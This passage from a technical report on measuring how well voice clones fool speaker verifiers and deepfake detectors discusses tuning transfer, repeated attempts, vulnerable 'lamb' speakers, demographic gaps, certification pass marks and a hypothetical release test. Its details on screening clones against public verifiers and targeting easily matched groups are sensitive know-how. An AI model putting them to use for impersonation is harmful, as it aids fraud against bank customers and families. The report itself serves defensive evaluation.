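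Practice against one defence doesn't necessarily help against another. One contributor chose the version of a generator that best fooled the stand-in detectors, but that version's clones were nearly useless against the organisers' verifier, with an EER of 2.1% compared with 1.9% for strangers. Extra processing can also make clones less effective against a verifier. When the researchers altered the clones from one generator to mislead a detector, AASIST's EER rose from 16% to 50%, but the verifier's fell from 45% to 34%. Software that estimates sound quality also rated the altered clones much lower, so they would probably be less convincing to a person.

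Evidence on whether tuning carries over from one verifier to another is mixed. In ASVspoof 5, processing aimed at one verifier also worked on a second, and raised the EER for the weakest generator in the test set from 10% to 29%. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) found in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* that another technique carried over poorly. Their samples matched between 36% and 90% of the women enrolled with the verifier they had targeted, but only 3% to 9% of those enrolled with three others, little better than unaltered speech. Samples from a voice-cloning system carried over better, perhaps because the tuning had changed the voice itself instead of adding noise that exploited one network's weaknesses.

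Testers should therefore try tuned clones against at least one verifier that was not used to tune them. They should also report how much tuning was done, since an 82% acceptance rate means something different after an afternoon of tuning than after a month. Untuned results are still useful because they show what an ordinary user could do. XTTS and YourTTS came ready-made, and both did better against the organisers' verifier than any of the three generators whose tuning Wang and colleagues describe.

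### Repeated attempts

Services usually allow more than one try, because genuine speech sometimes fails. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of clones and an attacker can make five attempts on an account. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%

But the same 10% could arise because the verifier always accepts clones of one target in ten and never accepts clones of the others. Further attempts are then pointless, and the success rate stays at 10% however many the attacker makes. In general, if pᵢ is the acceptance rate for target i and there are N targets, the share of targets whom the attacker can impersonate within k attempts is

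(1/N) Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ)

Here are three cases with the same average.

| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target at 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 88% |
| One target in five at 50%, the rest at 0% | 10% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| One target in ten at 100%, the rest at 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator can learn a good deal about how successes are spread across targets by making two clones of each target. Both clones would succeed for 1% of targets in the first case, 5% in the second and 10% in the third. With five or ten clones each, the evaluator can count how many targets had at least one clone accepted.

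This works only if the attempts are realistic. Sending the same file five times normally produces the same score five times. Five sentences generated from one short recording are better, but they may all share a fault, such as background noise that the generator copied. Clones made from different recordings of the target, or by different generators, are closer to independent. In a related result, Marras and colleagues allowed five attempts and found that choosing each new sample to match people the earlier ones had missed generally worked better than choosing the five samples that were most successful individually.

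Whether the spread matters also depends on what the attacker wants. For a fraudster targeting one particular executive, the average is a poor guide to the chance of success. Someone with a list of 1,000 customers can expect to get into about 100 accounts on the first try in all three cases. With five tries per account, they would get into about 410 in the first case and still only 100 in the third. Locking accounts after one or two failures would therefore prevent many break-ins in the first case but almost none in the third.

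A lockout also doesn't stop an attacker from generating many clones, scoring them on a public verifier and using only the best one on the real account. How much this helps the attacker depends on how well the two verifiers agree. To measure it, an evaluator could select clones with one verifier and report what share of them a second verifier accepts, alongside the share for clones chosen at random.

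### People who are easy to imitate

Biometric researchers have long known that some people are involved in more errors than others, a pattern they call the "biometric menagerie". As Marras and colleagues explain, "wolves" are people who easily match others, and "lambs" are people whom others easily match. A bank with a false accept rate of 1% may have many customers whom almost no stranger could impersonate and a few whom one stranger in ten could.

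Marras and colleagues tested how well an attacker could fool speaker verification without knowing anything about the victim. They created speech samples that resembled as many people as possible instead of one target. At a threshold meant to admit 1% of strangers, the average sample matched 69% of women and 38% of men in a group of 1,000 people whose recordings weren't used to make it. They suspect that the embeddings of many voices crowd together in some regions, and they also think that the networks are vulnerable to carefully chosen noise. Tests that use only clones of particular people would miss this kind of attack.

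It isn't clear that lambs are also easier to clone. A voice that resembles many others might be at greater risk because even a mediocre clone would be close enough to it. Generators may also copy typical voices better because their training data contains more of them, which would be consistent with McAfee's experience with unusual speakers. But how much clean speech a person has online could matter more than how typical their voice is.

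People whose speech is in a generator's training data may also be easier to impersonate, a particular concern for public figures. Wang and colleagues could check this because one of their generators happened to have been trained on speech from a dozen of the people in the test. Its clones of those people were no more effective (EER 42.5%) than its clones of everyone else (44.7%). A dozen people is too few to rule out a small effect, and the generator had trained on only about 2,400 of their clips.

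Researchers could test the idea about lambs with data they already collect, by checking whether the verifier's acceptance rates for strangers and for clones rise together across targets. If they do, a bank could identify its most exposed customers from genuine recordings alone and ask them for a second form of identification. Otherwise, finding the people at risk would require a test with clones.

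### How researchers grade face morphs

Researchers who study face morphing have developed ways to grade the attack itself. A morph is useful to criminals only if both people can use it, so the basic measure counts a morph as successful only when everyone who contributed to it gets a match:

MMPMR(τ) = morphs for which every contributor scores above τ / all morphs

The mated morphed presentation match rate counts a morph as successful only if it matches both people. If one person scores 0.8 against the morph and the other 0.4, the morph fails at a threshold of 0.5, even though the average is 0.6. When people make repeated attempts, one variant uses each person's best attempt, so more attempts can raise the result but never lower it. Another multiplies each person's share of successful attempts, so a morph that works 60% of the time for one person and 50% for the other scores 0.30.

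A later measure, Morphing Attack Potential, adds a count of the systems fooled. It is a table instead of a single number:

MAP[r, c] = share of morphs for which at least c systems accept every contributor in at least r attempts

To count in lower rows of the table, a morph must work more reliably, and to count in columns further across, it must work on more systems. A morph that succeeds once against one system counts only in the first cell. An international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, covers testing how well recognition systems resist morphing attacks.

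The same kind of table would suit voice and face clones. A clone has only one target, so each cell could give the share of targets for whom at least r of, say, five clones each get past at least c verifiers. Suppose two generators each have an average acceptance rate of 33% across three verifiers. The first always fools one verifier and never the other two. The second always fools all three for a third of its targets and never works for the rest. In the cell for five clones and one verifier, the first generator scores 100% and the second 33%. For five clones and three verifiers, the first scores zero and the second still scores 33%. The first generator is a serious threat to whoever runs the weak verifier, but replacing that verifier would solve the problem. The second threatens a third of its targets whichever of the three verifiers their bank uses.

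Such a table needs verifiers that differ substantially from one another. In ASVspoof 5, the stand-in verifier and the organisers' verifier were both versions of ECAPA-TDNN, and their training data overlapped, so a clone that fooled both would not have shown much more than one that fooled either. A better set would include networks with different designs and training data, and at least one commercial product if a vendor will agree. The thresholds also need to be comparable; for example, each could be set to give the same false accept rate on genuine speech.

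### Should a clone count if a detector would catch it?

The morphing measures don't account for detectors, and it is disputed whether a test of voice clones should. The choice affects how XTTS and MaryTTS compare. Wang and colleagues found that both did well against the verifier, but the detector AASIST detected uncompressed XTTS clones with an equal error rate of only 1.2% and classified most MaryTTS clones as genuine speech.

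The case for not counting XTTS's clones is that a failed fraud harms nobody. If banks run detectors, a test without one exaggerates the danger and might lead a developer to hold back a useful product needlessly. Such a test would also treat XTTS and MaryTTS as similar threats, although XTTS is much easier to stop.

One reason to count them is that some targets have no detector, such as a parent answering the phone or a service that checks only identity. Even a good detector may help less than its error rate suggests. The ASVspoof 5 organisers built one system by combining the scores of their verifier and a detector, AASIST. Against uncompressed XTTS clones, this system had a weighted cost of 0.40, on a scale where accepting everybody scores 1. A system designed as a single unit scored 0.08. AASIST could tell nearly all of these clones from genuine speech, so the combined system probably failed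 to use much of the information AASIST provided.

Detection rates also depend heavily on whether the detector's makers have seen the generator. Hong and colleagues' verifier accepted 82.7% of the clones from Bert-VITS2. Their detector had an EER of 0.83% for familiar generators and 24.84% for unfamiliar ones. If it missed Bert-VITS2 clones at those rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the verifier's, roughly 0.7% of the clones would get past both systems in the first case and 21% in the second, a thirtyfold difference for equally convincing voices.

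For a release decision, the stronger argument is for counting a clone that fools the verifier as a success, even if a detector flags it, and separately reporting how many of those clones also get past a named detector. The first number measures what the model can do, while the second, which may be out of date within months, estimates what would happen at a service using that detector. The detector's threshold should come from genuine speech, and its makers should have finished it before they had access to the new model.

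The developer can improve the second number. It could give detector makers a large set of clones before release, so that the generator is not new to them on the first day, and then publish the detection rate before and after they retrain. A big improvement would be a good reason to delay the release for a few weeks while services update their detectors, though this would not help a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone.

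## How risk differs between groups of people

An attack acceptance rate of 60% may be 50% for one group of people and 70% for another. A gap like this can arise in four places:

- The generator may copy some voices or faces better than others, perhaps because it saw more of them in training.
- The verifier may be looser for some groups, so that strangers and clones get in more easily.
- The detector may miss more clones of some groups.
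- Listeners may judge some voices less well, such as those with an accent they rarely hear.

A developer can retrain the generator, but only the services that run the verifiers and detectors can adjust those systems. An evaluator therefore needs to find out what causes a gap in risk between groups, as well as how big it is.

### Tracing a gap to its source

Suppose a bank uses one threshold for everybody, and an evaluator tests clones of people from two groups, A and B. The evaluator then repeats the test with a stricter threshold for group B, chosen so that the bank accepts strangers as rarely as it does for group A.

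| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept rate (FAR) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Clones accepted | 50% | 70% | 52% |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, so most of it came from the verifier and very little from the generator. (To detect a 2-point gap reliably, the evaluator would need nearly 10,000 independent clones per group.)

This method assumes that whatever raises strangers' scores in group B also raises clones' scores. If members of group B look or sound more like one another, only the strangers' scores will be higher. The verifier would then accept clones equally often in both groups at the common threshold, and the stricter threshold for group B would make the generator seem worse at copying that group than it is. Genuine samples can help check the assumption, because if they also score higher in group B, the verifier probably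 gives higher scores to all samples from that group, including clones.

### Measures of group differences

ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), part 10 of the standard 19795, covers how to measure and report such gaps. For two groups it uses the difference or the ratio between their error rates. For more than two, it compares the worst group with the geometric mean or calculates a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, give equivalent formulas. If eᵢ is the error rate for group i and there are K groups,

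difference = highest e − lowest e

ratio = highest e / lowest e

worst to geometric mean = highest e / (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K × Σᵢ eᵢ)

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) combines two Gini coefficients into a fairness index, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

GARBE = α × G(FAR) + (1 − α) × G(FRR)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much inequality in false accepts counts relative to inequality in false rejects. A GARBE of 0 means the groups have equal error rates. Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, multiply each Gini coefficient by K/(K − 1) because the coefficient tends to come out too low when there are few groups.

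An evaluator can apply the same formulas to clones. Here are the results for groups A and B, with the correction.

| | FAR, one threshold | Clones accepted, one threshold | Clones accepted, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.09 points | 20 points | 2 points |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| Worst to geometric mean | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

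The gap between groups in false accepts is nine more strangers accepted in every 10,000, while the gap in clones is 20 more accepted in every 100. Yet the gap in false accepts looks much worse by every measure except the difference. A report should therefore give the error rates alongside any index.

Ratios also fail when a group has no errors. At a FAR of 0.1%, Chouchane and colleagues could calculate a ratio-based index for only one of five verifiers. The Gini coefficient avoids this problem but depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups. In an example from the paper that introduced GARBE, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a coefficient of 0.25, and merging the two groups with 5 errors lowers it to 0.

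An index also can't distinguish a good verifier from one that is equally bad for everybody. Öztürk and colleagues tested general AI models that compare faces when prompted. One had an equal error rate (EER) of 34%, not far from guessing, and a Gini coefficient of 0.059 across four ethnic groups. The most accurate model had an EER of 5% but a higher Gini coefficient, 0.092.

The standard sets no acceptable level of difference and leaves that to regulators and buyers. A new project under the same number began in January 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body.

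### Face recognition

The best-known evidence comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from government databases. The police photos had labels for race, but the other collections had only country of birth. The researchers used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race.

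Some algorithms had false match rates for people from East Africa up to 100 times the baseline. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* responds that nearly all the rates were still below 1%, except for people from Somalia. Both are accurate, but the first is a ratio and the second is an absolute rate.

The absolute rates can be high, though. Verihubs, an identity-checking company, cites an example from NIST's 2022 follow-up in which a threshold that wrongly matched one in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 also wrongly matched about one in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over. The women's rate is roughly 700 times as high, and at nearly 3% it is a practical problem for a bank.

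NIST still publishes these comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025. It divides people into 50 groups, using five regions, five age groups and two sexes. Each algorithm has one threshold, set to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. NIST compares people only with others of the same sex, age group and region, which is a harder test than comparing them with random strangers. It reports the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and several summary measures, including a Gini coefficient.

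False rejections and false matches have different causes. NIST attributes many false rejections to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photos, because an algorithm gives some groups systematically different scores. This can happen when the training data contains too few examples of a group.

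NIST's demographic tests use photos of real people, so they measure how easily a stranger could pass as someone else, not how easily a face swap could. Other studies leave out impostors. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), carried out with the US General Services Administration, assesses equity only by how often genuine applicants fail. That helps a government avoid shutting people out of services, but it doesn't show which groups are easiest to impersonate.

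An evaluator also cannot assume that a new kind of verifier will have the same biases as conventional systems. Many conventional systems do worst on people with darker skin, but in one of Öztürk and colleagues' tests, white people had the highest EER with five of the eight models that gave usable results.

### Speaker verification

Chouchane and colleagues tested five speaker verifiers on nine nationalities, using one threshold for everyone. All five wrongly rejected German speakers most often, and four accepted strangers most often among Indian speakers. One verifier had a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 2.3% for Indian speakers and 0.2% for Irish speakers. It wrongly rejected 0.1% of the Indian speakers' genuine recordings and 2.8% of the German speakers'. Since this verifier accepted both strangers and genuine speakers more readily in the Indian group, clones of these speakers would probably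 also pass more easily.

However, each nationality had only eight speakers, who form 28 pairs of different people. If the researchers spread their comparisons evenly over those pairs, one pair with very similar voices could alone produce a FAR of 3.6%. The results show that one threshold can suit some sets of speakers much better than others, but they are weak evidence about Indians or Germans in general.

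Whether women or men have the higher error rate can depend on whether they are speaking their first or second language. In *FROST-EMA* (2025), a study of Finnish and Russian speech, the EER was 5.2% for women and 3.3% for men in their first language, and 3.3% for women and 4.3% for men in their second.

Calculating an EER separately for each group sets a different threshold for each, whereas a bank may use one threshold for everyone. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, therefore do not treat such figures as an assessment of fairness at a shared threshold. They also prefer absolute gaps to ratios when studying how noise affects group differences, because a near-zero gap in clean speech can produce a very large ratio.

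### Do clones of women succeed more often?

In a 2025 study, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested cloned voices on verifiers and listeners. After allowing for differences between cloning tools and verifiers, they found that clones of women succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than clones of men (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.97), a difference that was not statistically significant. With 7,047 speakers, this is good evidence that any average gap was small for these tools and verifiers. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that women's clones succeeded 3.2% more often, but their detailed analysis does not support that figure, so it is not reliable enough to quote as an established result. An earlier study with fewer than 100 people had reported a gap of more than 20%.

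Age had a clearer effect. Clones of people in their seventies succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often than clones of teenagers, and most age groups in between also had lower rates than teenagers. The analysis does not show whether the generators copied older voices less well or the verifiers were stricter with them.

Recording quality could also produce a gap like this. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added noise to the recordings they cloned from, the success rate was 22% with heavy noise and 80% with much lighter noise. If the older volunteers had worse microphones, their voices would appear harder to clone even if age made no difference. An evaluator should match recording quality across groups before comparing them.

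In voice conversion, the gender of the source speaker, who supplies the words, may also matter. In the workshop paper *Deepfake Voice Command Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems*, Micheletto, Orru and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of male and female source voices with male and female targets. Neither gender had a consistent advantage as the source, and success depended more on whether the pitch of the converted voice suited the target. A test that uses source speakers of only one gender could therefore understate the risk to people of the other, unless it allows for pitch.

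### Accents, languages and gender identity

Similarity scores can be misleading about whether a generator copies some groups better than others, because the encoder may score those groups differently. The PilotTTS clones mentioned earlier scored 0.047 higher in Chinese than in English. But real recordings on the same benchmark also scored 0.021 higher in Chinese, so nearly half of the gap may not come from the generator.

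*No-Shot Text-to-Speech* directly compares encoder scores with listener ratings for six cloning models and two groups of speakers. One group was people who do not identify as cisgender, whom the paper calls gender-expansive, and the other was a comparison group that the researchers assumed to be mostly cisgender. The table gives listeners' average similarity ratings out of 100 and cosine scores from ECAPA-TDNN, with the gender-expansive group first in each cell.

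| Model | Listeners | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| LinaSpeech | 40 / 59 | 0.384 / 0.457 |
| XTTS | 43 / 55 | 0.536 / 0.529 |
| ZONOS | 47 / 50 | 0.644 / 0.624 |
| CosyVoice2 | 63 / 56 | 0.755 / 0.716 |
| E2TTS | 72 / 65 | 0.754 / 0.707 |
| F5TTS | 75 / 68 | 0.759 / 0.712 |

Listeners thought that two models copied the gender-expansive speakers less well and three copied them better, so the direction of the gap depends on the model. For XTTS, listeners' ratings showed a 12-point gap that did not appear in the encoder's scores. For ZONOS, one of the study's three encoders gave the gender-expansive speakers' clones higher scores, another gave them lower scores, and the third showed no significant difference.

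However, the listening test included only four speakers from each group, and the two groups came from different collections of recordings. The differences may reflect those speakers or their recordings rather than gender identity. The disagreement between listeners and encoders is stronger evidence, because it concerns the same models and collections.

The result of a voice-cloning test also depends on how well the listeners know the target's accent. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites a study in which people could tell real recordings of their own voices from artificial ones 87% of the time, mainly by accent and prosody. It also notes that an existing benchmark of accents drew its ratings mostly from American listeners, who may not have known the accents well. A clone that flattens a Glasgow accent might convince those listeners but not the target's family. To measure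 the risk to people with that accent, an evaluator should recruit listeners who grew up with it.

There is less evidence that some kinds of listener are easier to fool. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that male listeners called 56% of clones genuine and female listeners 57%. But the study had only 15 listeners of each gender, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

### Detectors

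In *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) trained one type of network on four kinds of audio features and tested the detectors on ASVspoof 5, using the same threshold for men and women. With features that emphasise pitch, the reported detection rate was 47% for clones of women and 36% for clones of men. With an ordinary spectrogram, it was 50% for both. Whether detection rates differ by gender can therefore depend on the features a detector uses.

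It is less certain whether women or men were at greater risk. The paper's figures for these four detectors are consistent with one another only if about a fifth of the test recordings are clones, but in ASVspoof 5 about four-fifths are. The labels for genuine and cloned speech may have been swapped. If so, the pitch-based detector missed 36% of clones of women's voices and 27% of clones of men's, so women were at greater risk.

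Micheletto and colleagues also found a gender gap when they tested RawNet2, a public detector, on clones of Italian speakers without retraining it. The detector missed 4% to 7% of clones in the male-voice conditions and 17% to 35% in the female-voice conditions. It also flagged 40% of all genuine speech, but the paper does not break this figure down by gender. An earlier study that Fursule and colleagues describe found that detectors wrongly flagged men's genuine speech more often than women's. If RawNet2 does the same, it may miss fewer male clones only because it flags more male speech of every kind. To rule this out, an evaluator needs both the share of clones missed and the share of genuine samples flagged for each group.

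*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews evidence that gaps also exist between accents and languages, and that unbalanced training data makes them larger. Researchers studying face deepfakes have tried gender-balanced training data and training methods that penalise unequal errors, but according to the review nobody had applied these methods to speech. *DeepFense* (2026) calculates GARBE for speech detectors by gender, language and audio quality. Including audio quality is sensible because a difference in microphones can look like a difference between groups.

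### One threshold for everyone or one per group?

Most services use a common threshold, which is the argument for testing at one. If 70% of group B's clones get in, its members face that risk whatever the cause, even if the figure would be 52% at a bank with separate thresholds for each group. The argument for separate thresholds is that a common one mixes the verifier's faults with the generator's, so a developer might get the blame for a gap that would disappear with a better verifier. An evaluator can run both tests on the same clones, using the common threshold to measure the risk and the separate ones to look for its source.

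A bank that adopted separate thresholds would have to know each customer's group, and a mistake in its records would give that customer the wrong level of protection. ISO/IEC's definition of "differential treatment" would also cover this practice, since the bank would be treating people differently because of their group. The stricter threshold would also reject more genuine customers. If clones' and customers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the change that cuts group B's clone acceptance rate from 70% to 52% would raise its false rejection rate from, say, 2% to about 6%.

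The bank could instead apply the stricter threshold to everyone. If group A's scores follow the same kind of curve, its clone acceptance rate would fall from 50% to about 32%. Both groups would be safer, but the gap between them would still be 20 points.

### The average or the worst group?

If only one customer in twenty belongs to group B, the overall acceptance rate is 51%, which barely reflects group B's 70%. Reporting the worst group's rate avoids this problem but tends to overstate the true rate, just as reporting the worst type of attack does. The size of the error depends on how many people the evaluator tests, not just how many clones. Suppose ten groups each have a true rate of 50%, and each person's clones either nearly always pass or nearly always fail. The worst group will typically show a rate of about 67% with 20 people per group and about 53% with 500.

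Here too, the remedy is a second test on new people from the group that did worst. The evaluator should still publish the rate for every group with its margin of error.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes even more data. Measuring a FAR of 0.01% requires about 300,000 pairs of different people, so each group needs about 775 members, and even then the pairs are not fully independent.

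### Overlapping categories and missing labels

Results for each category alone can miss a problem that affects a combination of categories. A table with one row for women and another for people over 65 might hide a problem among older women from one region. But each combination includes fewer people than the categories that form it. *VIPBench* balances its 100 public figures across five varieties of American English, two genders and two age brackets, which gives 20 speakers for each variety but only five for each combination of variety, gender and age.

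Datasets often don't record which group a speaker belongs to. ISO/IEC advises against guessing it from the voice or face being tested, because a distortion in the sample could then affect both the label and the score. For instance, if a poor microphone made some men sound like women and also lowered their similarity scores, the verifier would seem to treat women differently. The comparison group in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* has this weakness, because the makers of the dataset used software to assign a gender to speakers who had not stated one.

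It is better to ask people which groups they belong to when recording them, but some have good reason not to answer. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* found only one suitable collection of gender-expansive voices, with 14 speakers. It warns that a large, public and well-labelled collection could expose its contributors to abuse, and suggests controlling access and involving transgender and queer people throughout its creation.

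## What result should change a release decision

Suppose a developer finds that a verifier accepts 62% of a new model's clones. None of the risk frameworks described earlier gives a threshold for deciding whether that is too many. The closest thing to one comes from the phone and identity-checking industries, which limit how often a product may accept a fake.

### Pass marks for phones and identity checks

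The compatibility rules for Android 17 sort biometric sensors into three classes by the share of fakes that unlock the phone. Level A fakes are relatively easy to make, and Level B fakes take more effort.

| Class | All fakes | Level A | Level B | What the sensor may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | Unlock the phone and release apps' encryption keys; the owner must enter a PIN or password every 72 hours |
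| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | Unlock the phone and log in to apps, but not release keys; PIN every 24 hours |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Unlock the phone only; PIN every 24 hours |

A phone in any class may accept up to 40% of one type of fake, so a sensor in the top class could still have a serious weakness. In 2023, critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* argued that even the 7% limit for a "strong" sensor was too lax and should be closer to 1%.

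Google measures fakes separately because false accept and false reject rates do not account for "an active attacker" (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, certifies biometric products. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), a fingerprint reader or similar component may accept at most 15% or 7% of each type of fake, depending on the level of certification. Software that checks a customer's identity remotely by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document may accept at most 7% of each type, and less than 4% of all fakes together. The testing laboratory tries 14 types of fake, with 15 people as targets.

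The software must also stop a user after five tries. Even with that limit, a fake that passes 7% of the time has about a 30% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries.

### Why a limit for a product isn't a limit for a generator

It would be a mistake for a developer to borrow the 7% and release any model whose clones succeed less often than that, partly because of how the tests choose their fakes. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, the test protocol behind the three classes, requires a fake to be good enough to match the owner when the phone's defences against fakes are off. Testers discard any type of fake that fails. This makes sense when testing a phone, because a bad fake provides no information about its defences, but in a test of a generator the share of bad fakes is a large part of the result.

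The fakes also differ from those a fraudster would make with a generative model. Android's protocol tests voice unlocking with recordings of the owner and with people who try to imitate the owner after listening to them. It tests face unlocking with photos, videos and printed masks. FIDO considers deepfakes that bypass the camera, but it only requires the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to check the document. A product could therefore have a measured rate of 2% without anyone having measured its resistance to the attack that a new video model makes easier.

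A phone also has other protections. A thief must have it in hand, and after a few failed attempts must enter a PIN. By contrast, a fraudster with a voice generator can call a thousand people in a week, and if 7% of them believe the call, there will be 70 victims.

Product limits can still help to judge a generator. If a product accepted 3% of fakes in its certification test but accepts 12% of fakes made with a new model, the certificate no longer describes the product's risk. The model's developer would then have a good reason to warn the product's vendor before releasing the model.

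### Tests that compare generators

Organisers of speech-generation contests have had to decide how to score generators, though not whether to release them. In the WildSpoof challenge, some teams built generators and others built systems to resist clones. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) scores the generators on similarity to the target, sound quality and correct words, and does not rank them. It scores the defences with the a-DCF, using the same costs and frequencies as ASVspoof 5. So the contest treats the generators as sources of attacks but does not score them by how many attacks succeed.

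*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a release decision needs. It tested 18 openly available cloning models and reported similarity, acceptance by a verifier and how well nine detectors could pick out the clones. It notes that a related assessment also tested entries to the 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest that used listening tests, as spoofing attacks. Here are five of the models. The first two columns of figures come from clones of 40 English speakers, and the last is the median equal error rate (EER) of the nine detectors on clones of ten speakers.

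| Model | Average similarity | Accepted by the verifier | Detectors' median EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.58 | 100% | 34% |
| Spark-TTS | 0.53 | 88% | 36% |
| MGM-Omni | 0.45 | 79% | 35% |
| FishSpeech | 0.43 | 92% | 8% |
| PlayDiffusion | 0.43 | 93% | 1% |

MGM-Omni has a higher average similarity than FishSpeech, but the verifier accepts fewer of its clones. Detectors catch most of FishSpeech's clones but are less reliable on MGM-Omni's. FishSpeech is therefore the greater risk to a bank without a detector, while MGM-Omni is probably the greater risk to a bank that has one. A release rule based on only one of these measures would miss one of these risks.

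The verifier in *RVCBench* seems to have been lenient, which may explain the alarming acceptance rates. It accepted about half the clones from a model whose average similarity was 0.25, which suggests a threshold near 0.25. In the preset-voice paper discussed earlier, a verifier of the same type accepted 5% of strangers at a higher threshold, 0.302. If the two verifiers score speech in similar ways, the one in *RVCBench* would accept more than 5% of strangers, a rate few banks could tolerate.

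The detection results also have a weakness, because the genuine clips were ordinary read sentences while two-thirds of the cloned ones used scripts from scam calls. Jin and colleagues warn that a detector could use differences like this, or differences in recording conditions, to separate the two groups without recognising synthetic speech.

### How many trials, and of how many people

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is

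upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Android's minimum test uses 100 attempts, ten on each of ten faces. Even if all of them failed, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so Google would have to require a bigger test to adopt the critics' 1% limit. A phone that scores exactly 7% in 100 independent attempts has a true rate somewhere between 2% and 12%.

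Showing that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer trials than measuring the rate. If there are no errors, 30,000 independent comparisons of different people are enough to show that the false accept rate (FAR) is below 0.01%, while measuring a rate that low takes 300,000 under the Rule of 30. FIDO's larger tests use 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs, just about enough to show that the FAR is below 0.01% if the pairs are close to independent. For one kind of identity check, the required FAR is 1 in 3,000, which a note attributes to the use of 100 test subjects, so the limit reflects what the laboratory can measure as well as what a bank needs.

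Clones of the same person are rarely independent. Let N be the number of clones, m the number per target and ρ the correlation between results for the same target, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a target's clones always succeed or always fail together. Then

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Jin and colleagues deal with this by resampling speakers instead of clips. They draw 40 speakers at random, allowing repeats, keep all the clips from each one, and recalculate the average. They do this 1,000 times to see how much the average varies. OZSpeech's clones had an acceptance rate of 50%, with a standard error of 0.04. With 4,000 independent clips, the standard error would have been 0.008. The 4,000 clips therefore carried about as much information as 156 independent ones, which implies that ρ was about 0.25.

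Extra clips would hardly have helped. WildSpoof requires 17,113 clips from each team, also of 40 speakers. If ρ were again 0.25, those clips would be worth about 159 independent trials, three more than the other test gets from 4,000 clips. Only recruiting more speakers would make the answer much more precise.

### An invented voice model, tested from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, a company is about to release Wren, a voice-cloning model. People will use it through the company's website, which checks that the speaker has consented. All figures below are invented.

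The company begins with the harm it wants to measure. A fraudster finds 30 seconds of a bank customer's speech in an online video, clones the voice and calls the bank's automated phone line. If that fails, the fraudster calls one of the customer's relatives.

The evaluators recruit 400 volunteers who agree to have their voices cloned. Half are native English speakers and half learned English as adults, and the evaluators match the two groups for recording quality. They make five clones of each person, each from a different 30-second recording. They have one day to tune Wren's settings on a public verifier that they will not use in the test. They then repeat the process with the best cloning tool already available to download, using the same recordings and tuning time. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much danger Wren adds beyond that of the existing tool.

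The evaluators choose two verifiers with different designs. Before making any clones, they set both thresholds to a FAR of 0.1%, using phone-quality genuine speech from 1,000 other people. At that setting, verifier A rejects 3% of genuine customers and verifier B rejects 6%. They also use a detector whose makers finished it before hearing Wren, with its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine clips. They pass every clone through a simulated phone line, then run it through both verifiers and the detector and record each decision separately.

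To test human listeners, the researchers ask each target to nominate a friend or relative who agrees to receive a test call within the next three months. In the call, the person hears a short message with a request to ring back on a new number. A researcher then comes on the line, asks whether they believed they were hearing the target, and explains the test. One hundred people hear a genuine recording, 150 hear a clone from Wren, and 150 hear one from the existing tool.

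Finally, testers make 300 independent attempts to clone somebody on the website without permission.

The results fit on one page. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the last column gives differences in percentage points.

| Result | Wren | Existing tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones accepted by verifier A | 62% (58–66) | 55% (51–59) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Native speakers only | 57% (52–62) | 54% (49–59) | 3 (−2 to 8) |
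| Adult learners only | 67% (62–72) | 56% (51–61) | 11 (6 to 16) |
| Targets with at least one of five clones accepted by A | 85% (81–88) | 80% (76–84) | 5 (1 to 9) |
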